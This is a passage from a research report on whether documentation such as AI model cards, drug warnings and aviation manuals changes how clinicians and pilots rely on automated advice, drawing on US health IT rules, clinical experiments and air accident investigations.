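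A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them, and some argued, as AMIA had, that the cards' real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body whose letter the proposal had cited, said it was pleased that the final rule included a number of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards.

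Opposition did change other parts of the rule. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. It dropped a plan to abolish all 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, providers had warned that they would have to verify these features themselves, and small and rural providers feared that they lacked the bargaining power to get them into contracts. Gayed approves of treating security differently from model cards, because buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor should explain its AI can be left to the market. But a small hospital also cannot easily find out which patients' data a model was trained on, and it has no more power to negotiate for a model card than for encryption.

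*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the estimated savings for the whole rule, which also removes many older requirements unrelated to AI, so the estimate doesn't show whether the cards were worth keeping. Handing responsibility to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many of the decision tools inside health records fall outside its review of medical devices. AMIA noted that FDA guidance issued in 2026 had narrowed that review in some areas. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for tools outside FDA review. A sepsis model that performed equally badly for all patients might still comply with that rule.

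Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. A large health system with its own AI committee can probably insist on this. AMIA warned that developers might turn formerly certified features into optional extras that smaller providers could not afford. If that happens to model cards, the hospitals that most often go without them will be those least able to test a tool themselves.

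The final rule also makes it harder to learn whether anyone reads the cards that remain. Gayed reports that developers no longer have to file annual plans for testing their products in real use, and that their reports of results now cover only certain functions for exchanging data. ONC had taken its figures on medication lists from such reports. Future evidence about model cards will have to come from hospitals, researchers or vendors who choose to collect it.

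## Does information about a tool or a drug change what clinicians do?

No published trial appears to have given clinicians a model card or a Model Facts label and recorded what they then decided. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed the label but did not test it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice help or harm clinicians' decisions. Thirty-four looked at clinicians' expertise and 19 at explanations, but the review lists no study of a card or label. Its search ended in May 2025 and excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it could have missed a small or very recent trial. Still, both sides in the dispute over the US model card rule seem to have argued without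 experimental evidence on whether a card changes clinical decisions.

Three studies in the review offer suggestive evidence. In one, sharing a system's performance figures raised clinicians' trust. The other two compared explanations of a single case with explanations of the model's design and overall performance, which is roughly what a model card contains. Case-specific explanations improved clinicians' performance more in one study and increased their agreement with the AI more in the other. This is what we would expect if general facts about a model can't help clinicians decide which of its answers to doubt.

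### Telling doctors whose data trained the model

The closest thing to a model card trial is *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 32 physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 versions of the same 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each physician first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a simulated machine learning model's predictions for that patient. Finally, they read a short text stating whether the model's training data had included patients like this one and how well the model had performed on outside data. At every step, they chose a treatment and rated their confidence in the choice.

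The physicians' confidence, and their rating of the model's reliability, generally rose when they read that the model had learned from similar patients and fell when they read that it had not. The study had no comparison group that skipped the text, so some of this change could reflect a second chance to think. But the procedure was the same whichever text they read, and confidence still moved in opposite directions, so the content probably mattered.

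Information about the training data had less effect on treatment choices. In one scenario, the patient had kidney disease, which the training data lacked, and the model predicted no survival benefit from red. After seeing that prediction, 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they then read about the gap in the training data, only three changed their choice again. In a second scenario with the same gap, nine changed after reading about it. There the model had also predicted worse side effects from blue, so some of its predictions favored red and others blue, and the physicians may have held their choices less firmly.

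The physicians may have stuck with their choices partly because they had committed to a treatment before they learned anything about the model. The card might have had more effect if they had read it first. It is also impossible to tell whether the switches were mistakes, because a simulated patient has no outcome. The sample was narrow too. Of the 284 physicians invited, 32 took part, none of them over 40, and 29 were still in training.

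In three scenarios, the physicians also learned whether the model had passed a further check, which tested whether it could reproduce the clinical trial's result in a matched group of patients. Their confidence rose when the model passed and fell when it failed, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check afterwards. One of the six physicians interviewed trusted the model more because of the warning about missing training data, which was meant to qualify its predictions: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it."

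The interviewed physicians also discussed the kidney disease scenario. With a researcher present, they tended to return to the treatment the trial supported once they heard about the gap in the training data, whereas almost none of the physicians in the survey did. Physicians may well know how they should respond to such a warning but not do so when unobserved.

An even simpler piece of provenance is whether advice came from a person or a machine. Bruun, White and colleagues, in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, found that clinicians gave more weight to advice about how soon a patient would die if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite among clinicians with a poor opinion of AI, who accepted advice more often when told that a human had given it. The origin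 of advice can therefore change decisions, but the direction depends on what the reader already thinks of that origin, and neither result concerns the quality of the advice.

### Biased advice and explanations that did not repair it

Clinicians need information about a model most when the model is wrong in a systematic way. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this situation with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half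 of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
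| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the ordinary one. The study gives no good reason to rely on heatmaps to reduce that harm. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

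University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap then highlighted irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as the low bone density common at that age. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that the model was relying on the patient's age, and discount the prediction.

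A model card could have made this bias much easier to recognise. If it warned that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, any clinician could tell when the warning applied, because the patient's age is at the top of the chart. Documentation should be most likely to outperform an explanation in cases like this. A simple experiment could test this by using the same cases and replacing the heatmap with the warning. The results would have little bearing on ordinary practice, though, unless developers find and disclose such biases.

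General knowledge about AI is probably no substitute for facts about the particular tool. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to a random half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the rest. The course didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it reduced their effect, because every physician had taken it.

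### When clinicians ignore good advice

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment seldom gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, so a label that made them more suspicious of the AI would have been the wrong remedy. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where doing so corrected a wrong answer and in 82 of the 569 where it made a right answer wrong, for a net gain of only 57 correct answers.

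If a label had made the dermatologists ten percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, they would have gained about 277 correct answers and lost about 139. Their accuracy would have improved by 2.6 points instead of one, because they had about twice as many chances to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. However, that ratio depended on how often the researchers made the AI wrong, and the calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a needless biopsy.

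The more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, so persuasion would also have had to work on the people least open to it. Jackson and colleagues found the same tendency in four of five other studies, where experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. Experts were also harder to mislead in the two studies that tested this. A label that made experienced clinicians less cautious could therefore reduce their stubbornness but also remove some of their protection against being misled.

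Averages can hide much of this variation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), had nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimate fetal age by eye from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the scan with parts of the model's training images.

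The estimates helped a lot, reducing the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The explanations brought it down to 14.3, a change that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so most of the participants would have done better to copy it. (Estimating age by eye is not part of their normal work, which makes their reluctance to defer rather surprising.)

Participants reacted very differently to the explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although with ten people only a very strong relationship would have shown up. Improvement did correlate with whether participants thought afterwards that the explanations had helped.

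The study suggests how a trial of labels could mislead, although it did not test labels itself. If a label made half of a clinic's staff rely more on a tool and the other half rely less, average reliance would barely change, and a researcher might report that the label had no effect. A trial would need enough decisions from each clinician to detect both changes, and enough cases where the tool's advice was wrong to tell which change was an improvement.

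### Trust ratings and correct reliance

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect in this literature. The trial tested a method that splits a cancer treatment recommendation into single claims and links each one to the guideline it came from. The 356 clinicians gave 21 ratings each, for a total of 7,476. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an effect of 0.94 standard deviations. More traditional forms of transparency raised trust by only 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

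This is a form of provenance record, though it covers one output rather than the whole model. A busy oncologist can use it to check a doubtful claim against the guideline without understanding the model, so it is a better candidate for improving decisions than most of what a model card contains.

However, the trial's result is about trust and does not show that clinicians became better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The links could have helped them check the advice, or simply seeing so many references could have reassured them. Even clinicians who read the references carefully can make mistakes, because a recommendation may quote a guideline accurately but be unsuitable for a patient the guideline does not cover. To test whether decisions improved, researchers would have to plant errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and count how many clinicians caught them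 with and without the links.

Few researchers directly measure what clinicians do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports. In Jackson and colleagues' review, only 5 of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and accuracy together, and only 2 took place in real clinical settings.

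In studies that did measure accuracy, explanations had mixed results. Of 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 5 found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, 6 found no effect and 2 found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations did particular harm when the AI was wrong, because they helped persuade clinicians to accept the wrong answer. Strong and colleagues report more favourable results, with 121 of their 140 studies positive overall, but that total combines accuracy, speed and whether users liked the system. I would not expect a model card to do better just because it describes the model and not the individual case.

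Clinicians' accounts suggest that a typical card lacks the evidence they most want. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an interview study of an AI that recommended treatments, participants wanted strong evidence that following the system improved patients' outcomes, and most commonly suggested a randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues' count of trials showed that hardly any AI device has such evidence, so most cards would have to leave it out. Five participants, mostly the more experienced, judged the AI by whether it agreed with what they would have done anyway. Documentation is unlikely to change the minds of clinicians who apply that standard.

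Clinicians also don't always look at the most informative part of the evidence. *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* reports interviews about formulas that estimate heart risk, which are similar to the models in this report but simpler. Clinicians often judged a study by its size, population, funder or p-value, and paid less attention to whether its design was sound. Checking the population is useful because it lets clinicians compare the study's patients with their own, as the hospital with the pneumonia model should have done. But a large sample can impress readers even when the study is poor.

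### What patients look for on a label

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 340 US adults saw labels for an imaginary AI smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The labels varied in eight respects. In one experiment, participants compared 16 pairs of labels and picked the app they would trust more and the one they would accept. In the other, they rated four labels one at a time.

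Four facts had the most influence: that a regulator had approved the device, that it was highly accurate, that a clinician would verify its results, and that it added something to usual care. Each raised the likelihood that a participant would trust the device by 14.1% to 19.3%, and the likelihood of accepting it by 13.3% to 17.9%. Information about data privacy and how the company managed safety problems had less influence. Whether the device had been tested on outside patients or only on the developer's own data apparently also had less influence, since it was not among the four.

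Two of the facts patients favour, regulatory approval and clinician oversight, guarantee less than they may suppose. Regulatory approval usually doesn't require a new clinical trial, and a clinician's review helps only if the clinician catches the tool's errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians provided that oversight, and the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. A label can lead patients to trust clinicians, and clinicians to trust regulators, even if none of them has tested the tool on patients like the one reading the label.

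Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, found a similar interest in outside authority when they showed prototype labels to 18 heart patients. The patients wanted more detail about the technology, but they also cared about its regulatory status and wanted the labels to be part of their existing care. Both studies measured stated preferences about hypothetical devices, so they don't show whether a patient would ignore a false alarm or take a true one to the doctor.

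### What drug warnings did to prescribing

Yoo and colleagues trace the idea of an AI label to the Drug Facts panel, which US over-the-counter drugs have carried since 1999, and to later "drug facts boxes", which summarise study results for prescription drugs. Official drug documents have been in use much longer than model cards, and researchers can follow their effects because insurers and pharmacies record what patients receive.

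*Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the FDA issued warnings or changed labels. Some communications had quick, strong effects, while many had delayed effects or none. Repeated warnings tended to have more effect than single ones, and they discouraged new prescriptions more than they stopped existing ones.

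Two of the review's findings matter most for AI. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients on a drug more closely, doctors generally prescribed less of it, and monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients also often affected groups the FDA had not mentioned.

The best-known example is the boxed warning that the FDA ordered for antidepressants in 2004. A boxed warning is the agency's most prominent kind and appears in a black border at the top of a drug's official information. Pooled trials in children and adolescents had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking antidepressants and 2% of those taking a placebo, with no suicides. In the warning, the FDA told doctors to watch young patients closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing the drugs.

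Christine Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, compared prescribing at 11 US health plans with the trend before the warnings. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below that trend by 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults and 14.5% among older adults. The FDA did not extend the warning to people aged 18 to 24 until 2007, and the warning never covered older adults, so much of the fall was among patients to whom the original warning did not apply.

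Researchers still dispute how much of this the warning caused and whether it did harm. The estimates assume that prescribing would have kept rising as before, and heavy press coverage came at the same time as the warning, so nobody can separate their effects. Lu and colleagues also found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose among adolescents and young adults, which they took as a sign of more suicide attempts. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other national data showed no increase. Completed suicides did not change. The evidence for the spillover in prescribing is stronger than the evidence that it led to deaths, but neither comes from a randomised trial.

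The parallel with AI is closest when a document is meant to make clinicians cautious only in certain cases. For example, a model card might warn that a tool performs poorly in patients over 80. Ideally, clinicians would respond like the drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study, who paid more attention when a known limit was likely to matter. The antidepressant evidence suggests that they might instead lose confidence in the tool altogether and disregard it for 50-year-olds as well. If the tool is mostly right, this would prevent a few instances of over-reliance but cause many of under-reliance.

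The comparison fails in other respects. Doctors hear about a boxed warning from newspapers, pharmacists, colleagues and worried parents, whether or not they read the label, but they usually have to follow a link to read a model card. A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, so a warning based on national trials applies fairly well across hospitals, whereas a model's error rate can differ from one hospital to the next.

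Prescribers can also act on a drug warning with a single decision, which is to choose something else. AI alerts typically arrive unrequested, and clinicians have to decide each time whether to believe them. Relying on a model appropriately therefore takes hundreds of decisions, most of which are never recorded, and this makes the effect of documentation harder to study. Lu and colleagues could count prescriptions in existing insurance records, but a hospital that wanted to measure the effect of a model card would first have to start recording which alerts its clinicians followed and which of those were right.

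## What does aviation show about documents and pilots' reliance on automation?

Airline pilots depend on automation whose test results they never see. Regulators examine the evidence that an aircraft's systems are safe, while pilots learn to use those systems from manuals, checklists and training. People can evidently rely on complex machinery without reading its test results, if someone competent has read them and passed on what users need to know. Accident reports describe what can happen when that information is missing, vague or contradictory. But radar data suggest that clear instructions don't ensure that pilots follow automated advice.

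### How aviation divides the reading

A manufacturer must show a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that a new type of aircraft meets the safety rules. The regulator also approves a flight manual. Airlines then adapt the manufacturer's manuals to their own operations, and their pilots train on that type.

| Document or training | Main users | Contents |
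|---|---|---|
| Certification evidence | Regulators | Analyses of possible failures, results of ground and flight tests |
| Flight manual | Regulators, airlines and pilots | The aircraft's limits, approved procedures and performance |
| Operating manuals and checklists | Pilots | How each system behaves, and what to do in normal flight and emergencies |
| Type training | Pilots | Lessons on the systems and practice, largely in simulators |

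The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's account of a collision over Überlingen, gives an example of this division. The collision-avoidance system involved had extensive documentation, but the bureau did not expect pilots to know all of it. They would typically learn what mattered to their own flights from company manuals and training.

Manufacturers and regulators turn evidence into instructions before it reaches pilots. If an engineer's analysis shows that a failed sensor can push the aircraft's nose down, for example, a pilot needs to know what that failure looks like and which switch stops it. Pilots therefore don't have to interpret the evidence themselves, as clinicians do when they read a model card and have to work out what a performance figure means for the patient in front of them. But pilots cannot easily tell when the manufacturer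 or regulator has left something out, and they depend on the quality of evidence they haven't seen, which was poor in the case of the Nimrod.

### A function missing from the 737 MAX manuals

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically if the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

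PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's investigation committee saying that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". The pilots therefore had no reason to know this function existed. They kept pulling the nose up without switching off the electric motor that MCAS was using to push it down.

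The investigators listed the guidance missing from the manual as one of nine contributing factors because it made a correct response harder. According to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019), they also blamed design flaws, insufficient oversight by US regulators, poor crew coordination and maintenance lapses. They did not rank the factors, so their report does not show how much the missing guidance contributed to the accident.

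Another of the nine factors concerned the aircraft's logbook. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their log entry left out the switches they had used and the continuous stall warning, so mechanics and the next crew lacked the most useful information available about the aircraft.

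Written guidance issued after the crash did not prevent a second one. Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise the problem and directed pilots to an existing procedure for switching off the electric trim. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, MCAS contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the pilots had switched off the electric trim but could not then move the trim by hand. They later turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

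Part of the regulator also lacked information about MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training requirements. (A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.) The FAA group's report omitted MCAS, as did the manuals and training materials for US airlines. An assessor who is misled can pass an omission on to every operator, and none of them would have a reason to question it.

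The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once in each event. Pilots also received revised procedures and had to train in a simulator. Because these changes were made together, no one can tell from the aircraft's later safety record how much the better manual helped.

### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle

In the Asiana accident, the manual covered the autothrottle but did not explain it well enough. The Boeing 777's autothrottle normally adjusts engine thrust to keep the aircraft at a chosen speed, but it stops doing so in a mode called HOLD. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew accidentally entered that mode while approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013.

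The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change.

At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots, but its engines were still at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at this point. The crew recognised that they were low and slow at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

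The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. One of the five contributing factors it listed was that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB* reports the more specific criticism that Boeing's training materials did not make clear when the autothrottle stops maintaining speed.

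The documents seem to have played a fairly modest role. A clearer explanation might have kept the pilot from pulling the levers to idle and expecting the autothrottle to maintain speed. But the crew could have caught the mistake by watching the airspeed, even without understanding the autothrottle. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and a better paragraph in the manual would not have removed any of these.

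A performance figure would have helped even less. The autothrottle did not malfunction, so a test report could truthfully have called it extremely reliable. The pilots needed to know when it would stop controlling speed, and to remember this during a difficult approach.

### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude on crossing courses near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots spoken instructions for avoiding a collision. The two systems coordinate these instructions, called resolution advisories, so that if one aircraft gets an advisory to climb, the other gets one to descend.

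The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. As the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued a climb advisory in the Tupolev and a descend advisory in the 757. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS "says climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The 757's crew followed their advisory and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

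The BFU examined what the written guidance contained about such a conflict.

| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Tupolev manual, on avoiding collisions | Air traffic control was the basic system, and TCAS would help if contact with it was lost |
| Tupolev manual, on using TCAS | Pilots must not manoeuvre against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots | TCAS was a "back-up" to air traffic control, but hesitating because of a controller's clearance would reduce its protection |
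| Procedures from ICAO, the UN aviation agency | Pilots could use their best judgement |
| ICAO's technical standards | A clear warning about manoeuvring against an advisory |
| Training leaflet from European regulators | Pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller |

The two clearest statements on the conflict were of little use to the Tupolev crew. The BFU observed that ICAO had put its warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications, and the European leaflet had no legal force for either airline. The Tupolev manual flatly banned manoeuvring against an advisory, and the crew broke that ban. But a pilot could read the rest of the manual as giving the controller priority, and one of its tables listed the response to a climb advisory as a "recommendation".

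The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to manoeuvre against the advisory. It also named documentation as a systemic cause, because rules and procedures from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The other systemic causes concerned staffing in Zurich, where managers had for years tolerated a controller working alone at night. Investigators gave documents a larger role in this accident than in the other two.

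Even so, the BFU could not establish why the captain followed the controller. It suggested that he may have trusted air traffic control, doubted TCAS or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. A clear rule would most directly address the last of these. The BFU also believed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

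In a smaller example from Zurich, a fuller document could have made no difference. Technicians' work on the radar system that night disabled a visual warning of approaching conflicts, and the written directives for the work did not explain this effect. The BFU judged that the omission had no consequence because the controllers had not read the directives, although they were required to.

### Accidents have no comparison group

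These reports show how a poor document can contribute to a disaster, and they concern professionals whose own lives were at stake, unlike the participants in most experiments on AI advice. However, they cannot show how far improving the documents would reduce the risk. Estimating that would require knowing how often pilots with good and bad manuals handled the same problem successfully, and investigators seldom hear about flights on which nothing went wrong. Many 777 crews had landed safely with the documentation that the NTSB criticised, and nobody knows how many of them entered HOLD by mistake and noticed in time.

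The accidents allow only a few comparisons, and the results are mixed. One Lion Air crew survived an MCAS failure without any information about MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew died after Boeing and the FAA had issued some. Missing information was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a crash, though it could still have made one much more likely.

At Überlingen, the 757's crew had more consistent manuals than the Tupolev's crew, and they obeyed TCAS. They had also practised responding to advisories in a simulator, which the Tupolev's crew had not, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. And only the Tupolev's crew were told by a controller to do the opposite of what TCAS advised. The manuals, the training or the conflicting instruction could each explain why the two crews behaved differently, and one collision is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

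### After the rule became clear

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when they conflict with a controller's instructions. ICAO later made this part of its procedures. The BFU also called for better training and for equipment that would automatically inform controllers of advisories, because the Zurich controller had not heard the 757's crew report their advisory.

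In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured what pilots do under the clearer rule. They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess all but 144 of them.

The stricter method checks whether an aircraft has reached the required rate of climb or descent eight seconds after the advisory. By that test, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and flew against 34%. The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, repeated both figures and called the trend alarming.

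The second figure is probably far too high. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react, followed by a gentle change in vertical speed of about 480 feet a minute each second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its pilot receives an advisory to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers expect has three seconds to slow the climb before the check, when the aircraft will still be rising at about 650 feet a minute. The stricter method can therefore count a correct response as a manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

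Michalski and Drozdowski's second method allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It gives very different results for defiance, but the results for compliance are still poor.

| Type of advisory | Followed, strict method | Followed, second method | Opposite, strict method | Opposite, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
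| Level off from a descent | 42% | 69% | 41% | 0% |
| Level off from a climb | 44% | 62% | 43% | 0% |
| All types | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

By the second method, another 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction but too weakly, and 9% had not responded. Open disobedience like that at Überlingen now seems rare. The poor results for climb and descend advisories are more worrying, because these advisories require pilots to leave their present course decisively. Among climb advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 78% of pilots were responding the same way at 12 seconds as at eight, so many weak responses were not just slow starts.

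Responding properly to a descend advisory appears to keep aircraft farther apart. In four close encounters where pilots followed the advisory, their aircraft passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet in two where pilots went the wrong way. The sample is small, and Michalski and Drozdowski caution that their study could not directly determine how much safety suffered.

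The data also don't show whether the clearer rule improved compliance, because the study has no matching measurement from before 2002. They do show that many pilots can fail to carry out a rule well even when it is clear and mandatory. This is under-reliance as this report defines it, but it is not necessarily distrust, since a pilot who starts to climb, but too gently, has still accepted the advice.

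### Why pilots might not respond correctly

One reason may be that pilots rarely get these advisories, although Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. Their data include 1,256 initial advisories in the nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year in that airspace would get one roughly every nine years. Drivers in Beggiato's study of cruise control tended to forget limits they had read about but not encountered, and pilots may likewise lose a skill they almost never use.

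Regular practice could help, but not all training covers the harder cases. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that only about 30% of training included advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Among pilots involved in cases where the crew did not follow an advisory, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training probably does not explain most of these cases.

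*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) gives better evidence about what works because it reports an experiment. Pilots complied fully with collision-avoidance advisories in 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme was effective. Automatic execution of the advisory increased the share of runs with full compliance, although it made compliance much worse when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

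Sometimes the wording of the advice itself is the problem. Crews repeatedly misunderstood an advisory to "adjust vertical speed", which was meant to make them climb or descend less steeply. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reissued its guidance. A later version of TCAS replaced the phrase with "level off", which pilots can understand without reading any guidance. Level-off advisories had the best compliance in the radar study, though they are also easier to fly than a full climb or descent.

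Manufacturers have also given pilots less to do. Airbus offers one function that reduces unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly the required manoeuvre through the autopilot or its guidance display. Airbus has an interest in promoting these functions, but they make sense if pilots know the rule and struggle to carry it out.

Automation also creates new ways to make mistakes, as at San Francisco. TCAS has a mode that warns of nearby traffic but does not tell pilots how to avoid it. Pilots should use this mode only in special circumstances, such as after an engine failure. In 14 days of flight data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights that used it for at least five minutes at higher altitudes, about 0.6% of the airline flights examined. They attributed most of these to pilots choosing the wrong mode. The traffic display looks much as usual in this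 mode, so a crew might not notice that they had lost the avoidance instructions.

### What crews and certifiers would receive for machine learning

Engineers can trace each part of a conventional aviation program to a written requirement, but they cannot do this with a neural network's weights. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the training data covered the conditions in which the aircraft will fly and how the finished model performs across them.

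EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance", in which a developer would define the model's operating conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, and document the training and the tests of the finished model. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards rules that developers could use to gain approval.

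The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The distinction matters for documentation because a test report on a fixed model can remain valid, but a model that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

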